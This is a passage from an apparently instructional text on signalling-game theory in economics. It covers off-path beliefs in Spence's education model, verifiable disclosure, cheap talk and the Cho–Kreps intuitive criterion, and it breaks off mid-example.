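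When education is continuous, no separating equilibrium survives if the employer assigns even a small positive probability c to the high type after every unused level of education. The low type would leave zero education, since any level below c costs it less than it adds to the wage. Pooling equilibria disappear more gradually. The low type can get 1 + c by deviating to zero education, or nearly 1 + c if workers already pool there, so pooling at s requires 2 − p − s ≥ 1 + c, or s ≤ 1 − p − c. With p = 0.5 and c = 0.2, workers can pool at levels up to 0.3. When c reaches the prior probability of the high type, 1 − p, only pooling at zero remains.

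### Belief in the high type

If the employer assumes that any worker with an unexpected education level is the high type, all unused levels pay 2. Both types can get as close to 2 as they like by choosing a tiny amount of education, so an equilibrium would have to give both of them at least 2. This is impossible because the average wage is 2 − p, so no equilibrium exists under this belief, however rare low types are.

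Here too, optimistic beliefs can upset the equilibrium only at small amounts of education. Spence describes an employer who keeps the prior when education is below some threshold and is certain of the high type at or above it. Everyone then chooses no education, provided that the threshold is above 2p. With p = 0.2, the pooled wage is 1.8, and at an education of 0.4 the extra 0.2 in wages equals the high type's cost. At higher levels the cost exceeds the gain, so the employer can be certain of the high type without upsetting the equilibrium.

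### How pessimistic the employer has to be

The lowest-type belief is sufficient for every equilibrium outcome, but most outcomes need much less pessimism. Take separation at s. The low type gets 1 and the high type gets 2 − s/2, so an unused level m tempts neither of them if

- 1 + q(m) − m ≤ 1, or q(m) ≤ m, and
- 1 + q(m) − m/2 ≤ 2 − s/2, or q(m) ≤ 1 − (s − m)/2.

Any belief that keeps q(m) at or below the smaller of these two limits supports the outcome. When both limits are above 1, every belief supports it. The two limits are equal at m = 2 − s. The low type would be the first to deviate below that level, and the high type would be the first above it.

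| Education m | Highest q(m) when s = 1 | Highest q(m) when s = 1.5 | Highest q(m) when s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 1.0 | on path | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 1 | on path | 0.75 |
| 1.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Separating with more education requires more pessimistic beliefs because the high type has less to lose by deviating. Each additional unit of s lowers the high type's payoff by 1/2, so the highest wage at unused levels that keeps it from deviating also falls by 1/2. At s = 1 the high type gets 1.5, and only the low type's limit matters. At s = 2 the high type gets 1, the same as it would get if it chose no education and the employer took it for the low type. It would therefore deviate to a lower education level if the wage there exceeded 1 by more than the cost of that education.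 The low type's limit is the same for every s, because separation always gives it 1.

Even at s = 2, the employer doesn't have to be certain that a worker with an unexpected positive level of education is the low type. Suppose the employer believes that such a worker is the high type with probability q(m) = m/2, capped at 1. This probability is 1/2 at an education of 1 and 3/4 at 1.5. For levels up to 2, a deviation gives the high type 1 + m/2 − m/2 = 1 and the low type 1 + m/2 − m = 1 − m/2, and beyond 2 both types get less than 1. Neither type can get more than 1 by deviating, which is the same limit as under the lowest-type belief. So this less pessimistic belief supports all the same outcomes, including pooling and the partly separating equilibria. A belief that was more optimistic at any level between 0 and 2 would not support the separating outcome at s = 2.

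Pooling has limits of its own, and these lie on either side of the prior:

- Below s, q(m) can be at most (1 − p) − (s − m), because the low type saves more by getting less education.
- Above s, q(m) can be at most (1 − p) + (m − s)/2, because the high type pays less for getting more.

With p = 0.5 and pooling at 0.3, the employer can believe there is at most a 0.2 chance that a worker without education is the high type. Keeping the prior belief is always enough to deter deviations above 0.3. In the pooling equilibrium with the highest education level, s = 1 − p, the limit at zero education falls to 0, so the employer must be certain that a worker without education is the low type.

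### Step beliefs

Spence's employer has a step belief. It is certain that a worker is the low type if their education is below a threshold, and the high type if it is at or above the threshold. Varying the threshold from 1 to 2, with the high type choosing exactly the threshold, produces the same separating outcomes as the lowest-type belief.

It is easier to imagine a real employer holding the step belief, because under it more education never lowers a worker's wage. Under the lowest-type belief, a worker who studied slightly longer than the high type would lose half their wage.

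If the threshold stays fixed, the step belief usually supports fewer outcomes. With a threshold of 1.5, it supports separation at any s from 1 to 1.5, since an employer who sees high types choosing 1.2 will pay 2 for that level, whatever they assumed before. It can't support separation at 1.8, because the high type would get 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 there but could get 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by moving to 1.5. Only a threshold of 2 or more supports all the separating outcomes.

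Pooling at a positive education level needs a smaller jump in the employer's belief. The employer is certain that a worker below the threshold is the low type, and keeps the prior for workers at or above it. Everyone then chooses the threshold, as long as it is no higher than 1 − p. Spence and Wolitzky both construct these equilibria this way.

### Who gains and who loses

| Equilibrium | Low type, p = 0.2 | High type, p = 0.2 | Low type, p = 0.5 | High type, p = 0.5 |
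|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling at 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Pooling at the highest possible level, 1 − p | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Partly separating, s = 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Separating, s = 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Separating, s = 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Separating, s = 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The low type does best when everyone pools at zero. Separation lowers its payoff by 0.8 when p = 0.2 and by 0.5 when p = 0.5, because it no longer shares a wage with more productive workers.

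When p = 0.2, the high type is also better off pooling at zero than in any separating equilibrium. Even at s = 1, the lowest level that separates the types, education costs it 0.5 and raises its wage by only 0.2. When p = 0.5, it breaks even at s = 1 and loses at every higher s. In general, the high type prefers separation at s to pooling at zero only if s is less than 2p. Since s is at least 1, high types can gain from separation only if they are a minority. Spence shows more generally that if a unit of education costs the low type a₁ and the high type a₂, some separating equilibrium benefits the high type when p is greater than a₂/a₁. High types can therefore be more common and still gain from separating when their cost advantage is larger.

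Some equilibria make workers worse off without benefiting anyone. Pooling at any positive education level gives both types the same wage as pooling at zero, but they also have to pay for the education. Separating equilibria with s above 1 are worse for the high type than the one at s = 1, and no better for the low type or the employer, who can already tell the two types apart at s = 1.

Whether the employer gains from separation depends on how one justifies the wage rule. Competing firms make no profit in any of these equilibria. A single employer whose loss is the squared gap between wage and productivity has no loss under separation and an expected loss of p(1 − p) under pooling, which is 0.16 when p = 0.2 and 0.25 when p = 0.5. But workers produce the same amount in both cases. Rasmusen notes that information about talent has no social value in this kind of model, since every worker would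 do the same job even if employers knew everything. Spence accepts that separation could be useful where it helps match people with jobs, though any education beyond s = 1 would still be wasted.

Different groups in the same market can also reach different equilibria. Spence considers men and women with the same mix of productivities and the same education costs, and an employer who can see which group a worker belongs to. High-productivity men might separate at an education level of 1.1 and high-productivity women at 1.9, which leaves them with 1.45 and 1.05 after education costs. The employer could apply the lowest-type belief to unexpected messages from both groups, because that belief supports both outcomes.

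The men could also separate at 1.1 while all the women pool at zero. With p = 0.2, every woman would earn 1.8 and educated men would earn 2, but after paying for their education those men would have 1.45, less than any of the women. Education has no effect on productivity here, but someone who saw only education and wages might conclude that a lack of education was keeping women's productivity down, and look outside the job market for the cause.

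## When the lowest type is not the worst belief

The lowest-type belief deters deviations well in the job market because both types of worker prefer higher wages, the wage rises with the employer's opinion of the worker, and any worker can choose any education. If any of these features is missing, the belief that deters best may be uncertainty about the sender's type, or certainty that the sender is some higher type. In some games, no single belief supports every equilibrium outcome.

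### Types that want different responses

Suppose both types of sender use the same message in equilibrium and get 0. After a particular unsent message, the receiver can respond with X, Y or Z:

| Response | Type 1 gets | Type 2 gets | Receiver gets from type 1 | Receiver gets from type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Z | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

If q is the probability of type 2, the receiver expects 3(1 − q) from X, 3q from Y and 2 from Z. X is therefore best when q is below 1/3, Z when q is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Y when q is above 2/3.

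Each type wants the receiver to mistake it for the other, just as a poker player wants opponents to fold against a weak hand and call against a strong one. If the receiver is certain that a deviator is type 1, it plays X and type 2 gains by deviating, while if it is certain of type 2, it plays Y and type 1 gains. A sufficiently uncertain receiver plays Z, and neither type gains. Renumbering the types doesn't help, because the receiver would still be certain of one type and the other would deviate. Keeping the prior works if the types are equally likely, but not if 90 per cent of senders are type 2, because the receiver would then play Y.

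The proof of the theorem fails here because replacing Z with X, the response to the lowest type, leaves type 1's payoff at −1 but raises type 2's from −1 to 1.

Types can disagree without causing this problem. If type 2 got −1 from X and −2 from Y, the two types would still rank X and Y in opposite orders. But both would lose from X, so being certain that the sender is type 1 would support the outcome.

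### When uncertainty brings the harshest response

Even if all types rank the responses in the same way, the receiver may choose the worst one when unsure of the sender's type. In the version of the job market with a single employer, the employer's loss is the squared gap between wage and productivity. Suppose the employer can also put an applicant through an unpaid trial before setting the wage. The trial reveals the worker's productivity, but it adds 0.16 to the employer's loss and lowers the worker's payoff by 1.5.

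Without a trial, the employer pays 1 + q and has an expected loss of q(1 − q). This loss exceeds 0.16 when q is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the employer holds a trial only when fairly unsure of the worker's type. Before any education costs, a low type who goes through the trial gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a high type gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Both would rather accept a wage of 1 immediately. Both types therefore prefer any wage the employer might offer to a trial, and they prefer higher wages to lower ones.

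Suppose half the workers are low types, nobody gets any education, and everyone goes through the trial. If the employer kept the prior after seeing an unexpected education, an educated worker would face the same trial and would also have paid for the education, so nobody would deviate. The lowest-type belief does not support this outcome, because an employer who was certain that a worker with an education of 0.01 was the low type would see no need for a trial and would pay 1, so both types would get that education.

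Uncertainty can also make the lowest type waste money in a separating equilibrium. Suppose low types choose an education of 1 and high types choose 2, and the employer is unsure about anyone with a different level. Low types get a wage of 1 and a payoff of 0. They would also get 0 by copying the high types, and at most −0.5 by choosing any other level, which would lead to a trial. High types get 1, and could get no more than 0.5 by switching. Low types pay for an education that identifies them as unproductive because having none would lead to a trial. This can't happen under the premises of the theorem, since the lowest type in a separating equilibrium always sends the message it would choose if its type were public.

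The theorem requires that a response senders prefer becomes more attractive to the receiver as the sender's type rises. The employer's payoff violates this premise. Every worker prefers a wage of 1 to a trial, but switching from the trial to the wage saves the employer 0.16 if the worker is a low type and costs the employer 0.84 if the worker is a high type.

### Evidence that only some types can produce

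A seller who can prove a claim about a product sends a message that sellers of worse products can't copy. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who may withhold data but not misreport it, and whose commission rises with the quantity sold. His report can be exact or vague, as long as it contains the truth. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, and the salesman discloses everything. Economists call this result unravelling. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) is another early source.

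Suppose a product has quality 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

- If all four sellers stayed silent, the price would be 2.5. Sellers of qualities 3 and 4 would do better by proving their quality.
- If only qualities 1 and 2 stayed silent, the price for silence would be 1.5, and the seller of quality 2 would do better by proving it.
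- If only quality 1 stays silent, the price for silence is 1. That seller would also get 1 by proving the quality, so nobody gains by switching.

Sellers of two or more different qualities can't all stay silent in equilibrium, because they would get a price equal to their average quality, and the seller of the best one would get more by disclosing it. The seller of quality 2 can't be the only silent one either, because the seller of quality 1 would then stay silent too, to get a price of 2. So buyers learn the quality in every equilibrium.

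The averaging argument from the job market gives the same result more quickly. A seller of quality t can get at least t by proving it. The average price in every equilibrium is 2.5, which is also the average quality, so no seller can get more than their own quality unless another gets less than theirs, and each seller must therefore get exactly t.

When vague reports are possible, many reports may go unused, and the buyer needs beliefs about them. The most sceptical buyer assumes the lowest quality that the report allows:

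| Report | Qualities that allow this report | Price from a sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 |
| "At least 2" | 2, 3, 4 | 2 |
| "Either 2 or 4" | 2, 4 | 2 |
| "At least 3" | 3, 4 | 3 |
| "Exactly 4" | 4 | 4 |

A truthful report always includes the seller's own quality t, so the lowest quality it allows is at most t. If buyers assume that lowest quality, no report can earn the seller more than t, so these beliefs support full disclosure.

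The belief that the product has quality 1 would deter unexpected reports even better, but it would contradict the evidence in most of them. The definition of equilibrium in *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) requires the receiver, after any message on or off the path, to rule out the states in which the sender could not have sent it. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) compares this rule with a weaker one that leaves beliefs unrestricted after disclosures of probability zero. Unravelling can fail under the weaker rule, because a buyer could respond to proof of quality 4 by believing that the quality is 1. All four sellers could then stay silent at a price of 2.5, since no proof would earn more.

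Scepticism about silence also has less effect when some sellers have another reason to be silent. Suppose half the sellers of each quality have no proof, and buyers can't tell which ones. In one equilibrium, sellers with proof of quality 3 or 4 disclose it and everyone else is silent. Silent products then have an average quality of about 2.17, so a seller with proof of quality 2 prefers to conceal it. Because silence is on the path, Bayes' rule determines buyers' beliefs, and they can't simply assume the worst. A cost of disclosure can have a similar effect. If proving quality costs 0.6, sellers of qualities 1 and 2 can both stay silent at a price of 1.5, since the seller of quality 2 would keep only 1.4 after proving it.

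Bayes' rule can also require scepticism. In *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023), a sender privately acquires information before deciding what to disclose. If the sender can prove news better than the prior, then in every equilibrium each message comes only from the lowest type able to send it. The receiver therefore correctly assumes the lowest such type after every on-path message too.

### Worst-case types

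When all sellers want higher prices, it is natural to suspect the lowest type able to send a message. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give a condition that covers other preferences. Among the types able to send each message, there must be a worst-case type that none of the others would gain by imitating. They also assume that a sender never does better by fully revealing its type than under some other belief consistent with that type.

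Together these assumptions deter every unexpected message. If the receiver attributes such a message to that message's worst-case type, the sender gets no more than it would by revealing its own type, and its equilibrium payoff is at least that high. Types can rank the receiver's responses differently, as long as none wants to pass for the worst-case type.

The example with responses X, Y and Z has no worst-case type. Suppose each type can prove what it is, and both can also send a vague message that does not itself affect their payoffs. A type that proves itself gets −1, and one that passes for the other gets 1. If the receiver attributes the vague message to either type, the other will send it. Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez (2014), in *Certifiable Pre‐Play Communication*, characterise the games in which full disclosure is possible when the receiver attributes each deviation to a single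 type. As they explain in an online appendix, their method attributes deviations to a worst-case type of the "masquerade relation", which concerns what types would gain by passing for one another. Although certainty about one type cannot support full disclosure in this example, an uncertain belief does so by leading the receiver to choose Z, which gives both types −1, no more than they get by disclosing.

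### The harshest belief that the evidence allows

Lou's lemma, the result closest to the theorem, relies on the harshest belief consistent with the disclosed evidence and doesn't mention a lowest type. That belief may give weight to more than one state, because Lou considers every belief the evidence allows. If the dean in Lou's example ordered an outside review whenever they were unsure about the professor's research, and the professor disliked the review even more than getting no raise, the dean's response to inconclusive evidence would be harshest when they were unsure.

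A vaguer report leaves at least as many beliefs open, so the worst case for the sender is at least as bad. Lou uses this to narrow the deviations worth checking. A sender with unexpected evidence does best either to disclose it fully or to imitate a sender whose report the receiver expects.

Even the harshest belief can't deter some deviations. In Lou's example, the dean gives the professor a small raise, worth 1, if the research has at least a 2/5 chance of being good, and a big raise, worth 1.2, if the chance is at least 4/5. Suppose the dean expects the professor to run one experiment, and a favourable result brings the chance to exactly 2/5, enough for the small raise. The professor could then secretly run a second, conclusive experiment, disclosing the result to get the big raise if the research is good, and concealing it to keep the small raise if not. This gives an expected payoff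 of 0.4 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.08 instead of 1. The dean can't deter this by assuming the worst about an unexpected second result, because a disclosed result that proves the research is good rules out any other belief.

### When the highest type is the harshest belief

If every sender wants a low response, as taxpayers want a low tax assessment, senders like the lowest-type belief best. The theorem holds again if we reverse the order of both types and responses, which makes the highest type the worst belief.

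*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) studies an auditor who knows the proper accounting value of an asset, X, and a manager who knows only that X lies between 1 and 9. The auditor is the sender and names a range that must contain X. The manager then proposes a value for the accounts and wants it to be as high as possible. If the proposal is within 1 of X, the auditor accepts it and loses the square of its distance from X. Otherwise, the auditor rejects it and loses 1.

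In one equilibrium the auditor says whether X is between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5, or between 5 and 9, and the manager proposes 2, 4 or 8. If the auditor gives any other range, the manager believes X is at the top of it, which Matsuno calls a "wishful" belief, and proposes 1 more than the top.

Suppose X is 6. In equilibrium, the auditor names the range from 5 to 9, the manager proposes 8, and the auditor rejects the proposal at a cost of 1. The auditor could name the range from 5 to 7 instead. A manager with the lowest-type belief would conclude that X is 5 and propose 6, which is what the auditor wants. A wishful manager would conclude that X is 7 and propose 8 again, so the auditor would gain nothing. The same holds for any unexpected range. Since X can't be above the top of a truthful range, a proposal 1 above the top is always at least 1 too high. The auditor's cost is then 1, whether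 they reject the proposal or accept one that is exactly 1 too high, and the equilibrium cost is never more than 1.

The wishful belief works because the auditor has to be truthful. If an auditor whose X was 8 could name the range from 5 to 7, the wishful manager would propose 8, which is exactly what the auditor wanted. Reversing the order of types would not be enough to explain why the belief works, because the auditor doesn't always prefer lower proposals. When X is 6, for example, the auditor prefers a proposal of 6 to one of 5 or 7.

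### Random responses and no lowest type

Cho and Sobel's assumption A1′ requires types to agree on how they rank definite responses, and their A1 also requires agreement about random ones. Two types can both prefer more money to less and still disagree about gambles. A type that cares only about the average would choose an even chance of 0 or 3 over a certain payment of 1, while a more cautious type would take the 1.

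The theorem's proof allows for types to disagree about which belief is worse when the receiver chooses whether to randomise, but this disagreement could matter if the sender didn't know which of several receivers, with different tastes, it faced. Suppose one belief led every receiver to pay 1, while another led half of them to pay 0 and half to pay 3. The cautious type would consider the second belief worse, while the other type would consider the first worse.

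A set of types without a lowest member causes a different difficulty. Let productivity be spread evenly over all values above 1 and up to 2, and let education still cost m divided by productivity. If everyone pools at an education of 0.4, the wage is 1.5, and workers with productivity close to 1 get little more than 1.1 after the cost of education. To keep all of them from dropping their education, the employer must pay an uneducated worker no more than 1.1, which a belief that this worker's productivity is 1.1 would support. Pooling at 0.49 requires the employer to expect productivity of 1.01 or less, and pooling at 0.499 requires 1.001 or less. Each pooling level below 0.5 is supported by some belief, but no single belief supports them all, because expected productivity is above 1 under any belief and is therefore too high for levels close enough to 0.5. If productivity could also be exactly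 1, an employer certain that an uneducated worker had that productivity would support all of these levels and 0.5 as well.

### Cheap talk

In a cheap-talk game, the message has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, compare these games with Spence's and state the theorem informally for models like his, where attributing unsent messages to the lowest type is "the least restrictive off-the-path belief". But in cheap talk, senders may not always want higher responses, so the lowest-type belief can rule out equilibria that other beliefs support.

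In one example, the type is 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The receiver wants a response equal to the type, and the sender wants one slightly higher, say by 0.1. In a "babbling" equilibrium, the messages convey nothing and the receiver always chooses 1/2. Suppose one message goes unsent, and the receiver would attribute it to type 0 and respond with 0. Type 0, whose ideal response is 0.1, prefers this to 1/2 and would send the message. The lowest-type belief therefore doesn't support babbling with an unsent message, but the prior belief does, because the receiver would still choose 1/2.

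But the same outcome can occur without any unsent messages. If every type picks at random from all available messages, the receiver's belief after each message is the prior, by Bayes' rule, and the receiver still chooses 1/2. Any cheap-talk equilibrium can be changed in a similar way. All the types that use a given message can divide that use between it and the unsent messages, in the same proportions for every type. Each of these messages then leads to the same belief as the original, so no response changes. For this reason, refinements that work through unused messages have no effect on pure cheap talk, as *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) also observes. The argument does not extend to costly messages, because no type will send a more costly message that gets it the same response.

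Chen and colleagues respond by restricting the lowest type's payoff directly, with a "no incentive to separate" condition that requires the lowest type to do at least as well in equilibrium as it would if it could prove its type. All equilibria in models like Spence's meet this condition, because the lowest type can never get less there. In the cheap-talk example, the condition rules out babbling but allows both full revelation and an equilibrium in which type 0 reveals itself and the other two types share a message. In the standard cheap-talk model, under a common regularity condition, only the equilibrium with the most distinct responses satisfies "no incentive to separate".

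One argument for the condition changes the game slightly, for example by adding a small cost of lying or a small chance that players are naively honest and trusting. Chen and colleagues show that as these changes shrink to nothing, certain well-behaved equilibria of the altered games can converge only to cheap-talk equilibria that meet the condition. This is a reason to consider what the lowest type could get by revealing itself, even when every message is in use.

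### One response for every type

When the premises fail, the general condition of Koessler, Laclau and Tomala still applies. For each unsent message, there must be a single response that is optimal for the receiver under some belief and that deters every type from sending the message. Cho and Sobel also allow this response to be random. With hard evidence, the belief may include only types that can send the message, and the response needs to deter only those types.

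When there are finitely many responses, one can rule out those that would make some type better off than in equilibrium, then look for a belief that makes one of the remaining responses optimal. In the example with X, Y and Z, X would make type 2 better off and Y would make type 1 better off. Z would make neither better off and is optimal when q is 1/2, so that belief supports the equilibrium outcome.

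If Z is unavailable, each remaining response gives one type a reason to deviate, but the receiver may still deter both types by randomizing. The receiver is indifferent between X and Y when q is 1/2. If they then play Y with probability y, type 1 gets 2y − 1 and type 2 gets 1 − 2y. One type gains by deviating unless y is exactly 1/2, so only one belief and one mixture support the outcome.

If type 1's payoff from Y rises from 1 to 2, y must be at most 1/3 to deter type 1 but at least 1/2 to deter type 2. No response deters both, so no off-path belief can now support the outcome as an equilibrium, even though the receiver could deter either type alone.

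## The intuitive criterion

In the separating equilibrium with an education of 1.5, an employer with the lowest-type belief assumes that a worker with an education of 1.2 is the low type, although only the high type could gain by choosing that level. In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed the intuitive criterion, a test that rejects such beliefs and the equilibria that need them.

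The intuitive criterion assumes that the sender chose an unexpected message on purpose, whereas theorists who justify off-path beliefs with trembles treat it as a mistake. The criterion uses forward induction. Under this reasoning, the receiver should suppose that a deviating sender expects a response that makes the deviation reasonable (Manea, 2016, *Equilibrium Refinements*).

### The best case, then the worst case

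A message is equilibrium-dominated for a type if sending it would leave that type worse off than in equilibrium under every response the receiver could justify. The intuitive criterion first deletes those types, then tests the equilibrium against the remaining beliefs. Zeng describes this as a best-case analysis for the sender followed by a worst-case one.

Let u*(t) be type t's payoff in an equilibrium where no type sends the message m. For any set S of types, let BR(S, m) be the set of responses to m that are optimal under some belief that gives S probability one. Let T be the set of all types.

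1. Keep only the types that could do at least as well with m as in equilibrium: D(m) = {t : max u(t, m, a) ≥ u*(t)}, where the maximum is over the responses a in BR(T, m).
2. The equilibrium fails if some type t would gain from m even under the worst response that a belief about the remaining types can justify: min u(t, m, a) > u*(t), where the minimum is over the responses a in BR(D(m), m).

An equilibrium passes the criterion if it does not fail at any unsent message. If the first step deletes every type, the receiver may hold any belief about the sender's type after m, since no type could gain by sending it.

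Both steps consider only receiver responses that are optimal under some belief. Manea shows why with a receiver who could pay the sender a million dollars. Every type would deviate for that much, so if the response counted, the first step would delete no types. But the receiver would not want to pay under any belief, so the sender can't reasonably hope for it.

Wolitzky expresses the idea as an implicit speech in which the sender says they would have no reason to send m if they were one of the deleted types, so the receiver should believe they are one of the others. The receiver already reasons this way about messages that senders do use. In equilibrium, a type never sends a message that is sure to give it less than its equilibrium payoff, so Bayes' rule gives that type probability zero after such a message. The criterion extends this reasoning to messages that no type sends.

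The argument assumes that a sender who deviates gives up their equilibrium payoff. The main objection is that it also holds the receiver's beliefs about on-path messages fixed. Cho and Kreps themselves wrote that the criterion was "not completely intuitive", and Zeng quotes a later remark by Kreps that what counts as intuitive is "largely subjective".

Kreps and Sobel trace the informal use of the argument to Grossman's 1981 paper on warranties. They also give a more theoretical reason to accept it, based on strategic stability, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986. Roughly, a stable outcome has to survive every pattern of sufficiently rare trembles, whereas a sequential equilibrium needs only one pattern that produces its beliefs. In finite signalling games, every strategically stable outcome satisfies the intuitive criterion, barring unusual coincidences among the payoffs.

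### The lowest type that remains

The first step narrows the types that the receiver may suspect after message m to the set D(m), but the receiver may still be certain that the sender is the lowest type in that set. Under the premises of the theorem about lowest-type beliefs, no other belief about the types in D(m) leads to a lower response. By the same replacement argument as before, if any belief confined to D(m) deters every type from sending m, this one does too.

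One can therefore test an equilibrium in such a game by finding the lowest type left in D(m) for each unsent message m, then checking whether any type would gain by sending that message if the receiver were certain of facing that lowest type. If the criterion's first step doesn't delete the lowest type of all, the lowest-type belief is still allowed and the criterion changes nothing.

The sceptical buyers in the disclosure game reasoned similarly when they assumed the lowest quality that a seller's report allowed. Sellers of worse products couldn't make that report, whereas the lower types here could send the message but have no reason to. Which types can be excluded therefore depends on the equilibrium, as it doesn't with hard evidence, because a type that is doing well has more to lose by deviating. For example, an education of 0.3 can rule out the low type in one equilibrium of the job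 market game but not in another.

### What survives in the two-type job market

The wage can't exceed 2 under any belief, so with an education of m the low type gets at most 2 − m and the high type at most 2 − m/2. The test compares these limits with the equilibrium payoffs. In the equilibrium with an education of 1.5, the low type gets 1 and the high type gets 1.25.

| Unused education level | Most the low type could get | Most the high type could get | Types that remain | Lowest wage the employer may pay |
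|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | both | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.55 | both | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.80 | 1.40 | high | 2 |
| 1.8 | 0.20 | 1.10 | neither | 1 |

At level 1.2 only the high type remains, so the employer has to pay 2, and the high type deviates. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium required the employer to put a probability of at most 0.85 on the high type at this level, but the intuitive criterion requires a probability of 1, so no belief satisfies both.

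The same happens in every separating equilibrium where the high type's education, s, is above 1. Any level m between 1 and s is dominated for the low type, because 2 − m is less than 1. The high type would get 2 − m/2, which is more than its equilibrium payoff of 2 − s/2.

When both types pool at an education of k, they earn a wage of 2 − p. The low type's payoff is 2 − p − k, so any level m above k + p is dominated for it, because even a wage of 2 would leave it worse off. The high type gains from moving to m at a wage of 2 if m is below k + 2p. The pooling equilibrium therefore fails the intuitive criterion, because a deviation to any level between k + p and k + 2p could benefit only the high type. For example, with p = 0.2 and k = 0, both types receive 1.8. An education of 0.3 would give the low type at most 1.7, but could give the high type 1.85.

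Manea's proof covers these equilibria and the partly separating ones together. Suppose both types sometimes choose k, at a wage of w. Since some of these workers are low types, w is below 2. At an education of k + (2 − w), a wage of 2 would leave the low type as well off as at k, because the extra education would cost as much as the wage increase. It would cost the high type only half as much, so the high type would be better off. A slightly higher level is dominated for the low type but still attractive to the high type, so the equilibrium fails the intuitive criterion.

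With p = 0.5, for example, the partly separating equilibrium at an education level of 0.75, where the wage was 1.75, fails the criterion at every level between 1 and 1.25. The equilibrium in which some high types get no education and earn a wage of 1.25, while the rest choose an education level of 1.5, fails it at every level between 0.75 and 1.5.

Only the least-cost separating outcome survives the intuitive criterion, with the low type choosing education 0 and the high type choosing 1. Neither type could gain by choosing more than 1, even if the employer paid a wage of 2. Both types could gain at that wage from a level between 0 and 1, so the employer may still attribute such a choice to the low type and pay 1. The outcome therefore still relies on the employer's pessimism about small amounts of education, as it did before the refinement.

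This result does not depend on how common low types are. If one worker in a hundred is a low type, pooling at zero education gives everyone 1.99. That equilibrium still fails the intuitive criterion, because at an education of 0.015 a low type could get at most 1.985, while a high type could get 1.9925. High types then end up with 1.5.

This result depends on workers being able to choose an education level in the right range. If education comes in steps of half a unit and p = 0.2, pooling at zero education passes the criterion, because the smallest possible deviation would leave the low type with at most 1.5 and the high type with at most 1.75, and both already get 1.8. In Rasmusen's example, with productivities of 2 and 5.5, the only possible deviation is in the range. A unit of education would leave the less productive worker with at most 1.5 instead of the pooled wage of 3.75. The employer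 must therefore attribute the deviation to the more productive worker, who gains from it, so the pooling equilibrium fails.

### Beer and quiche

The best-known example from Cho and Kreps's paper is a game about breakfast, which Manea and Wolitzky both teach. The sender is wimpy with probability 0.1 and surly with probability 0.9, and orders either beer or quiche. The receiver sees the order and decides whether to start a fight. Wimpy senders prefer quiche and surly ones prefer beer. A sender gets 1 for having the preferred breakfast and 2 for avoiding a fight:

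| Sender | Beer, no fight | Beer, fight | Quiche, no fight | Quiche, fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimpy | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Surly | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The receiver gets 1 for fighting a wimpy sender or leaving a surly one alone, and 0 otherwise, so the receiver fights if the probability of a wimpy sender is above one half.

In every equilibrium, both types order the same breakfast. Suppose first that a fight is no more likely after beer than after quiche. Surly senders then order beer, so at most a tenth of beer drinkers are wimpy, and the receiver does not fight them. Only a wimpy sender could order quiche, so the receiver would fight anyone who did. Wimpy senders would get 1 from quiche and 2 from beer, so they order beer too. Now suppose that a fight is less likely after quiche. Wimpy senders then order quiche, so anyone who ordered beer would be surly and the receiver would not fight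 them. That contradicts the assumption that a fight is less likely after quiche, so nobody orders beer and both types order quiche.

This leaves one equilibrium outcome in which everyone drinks beer and one in which everyone eats quiche. The receiver doesn't fight in either, because 90 per cent of senders are surly. To keep the type that prefers the other breakfast from switching, the receiver must fight with a probability of at least one half after the unexpected order, which requires believing that the sender is wimpy with a probability of at least one half. The wimpy type is the lowest type here, since both types dislike fights, and the lowest-type belief supports both outcomes. The prior belief supports neither, because a receiver who still thought there was only a 10 per cent chance of a wimpy sender would not fight.

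In the equilibrium where everyone eats quiche, wimpy senders get 3. Beer could give them at most 2, so the first step rules them out as possible beer drinkers. Surly senders get 2 and could get 3 from beer. The receiver must therefore conclude that a beer drinker is surly and leave them alone, so surly senders order beer and the equilibrium fails.

When everyone drinks beer, surly senders get 3 and could only lose by ordering quiche. Wimpy senders get 2 and could get as much as 3 by switching. The receiver must therefore believe that anyone who orders quiche is wimpy, which is also the harshest possible belief. The receiver would then fight, and a wimpy sender who switched would get only 1, so the equilibrium passes the intuitive criterion.

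### Three types

When there are only two types, deleting one identifies the sender, but with three the receiver may still be able to attribute the message to more than one type. Zeng uses an example from a 1993 paper by Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite in which productivity is 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. An education of m again costs m divided by productivity, and the wage is again the expected productivity.

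In one equilibrium, types 1 and 2 get no education and type 3 chooses 3.27. The wage without education is

(0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 2) / 0.55 = 1.36.

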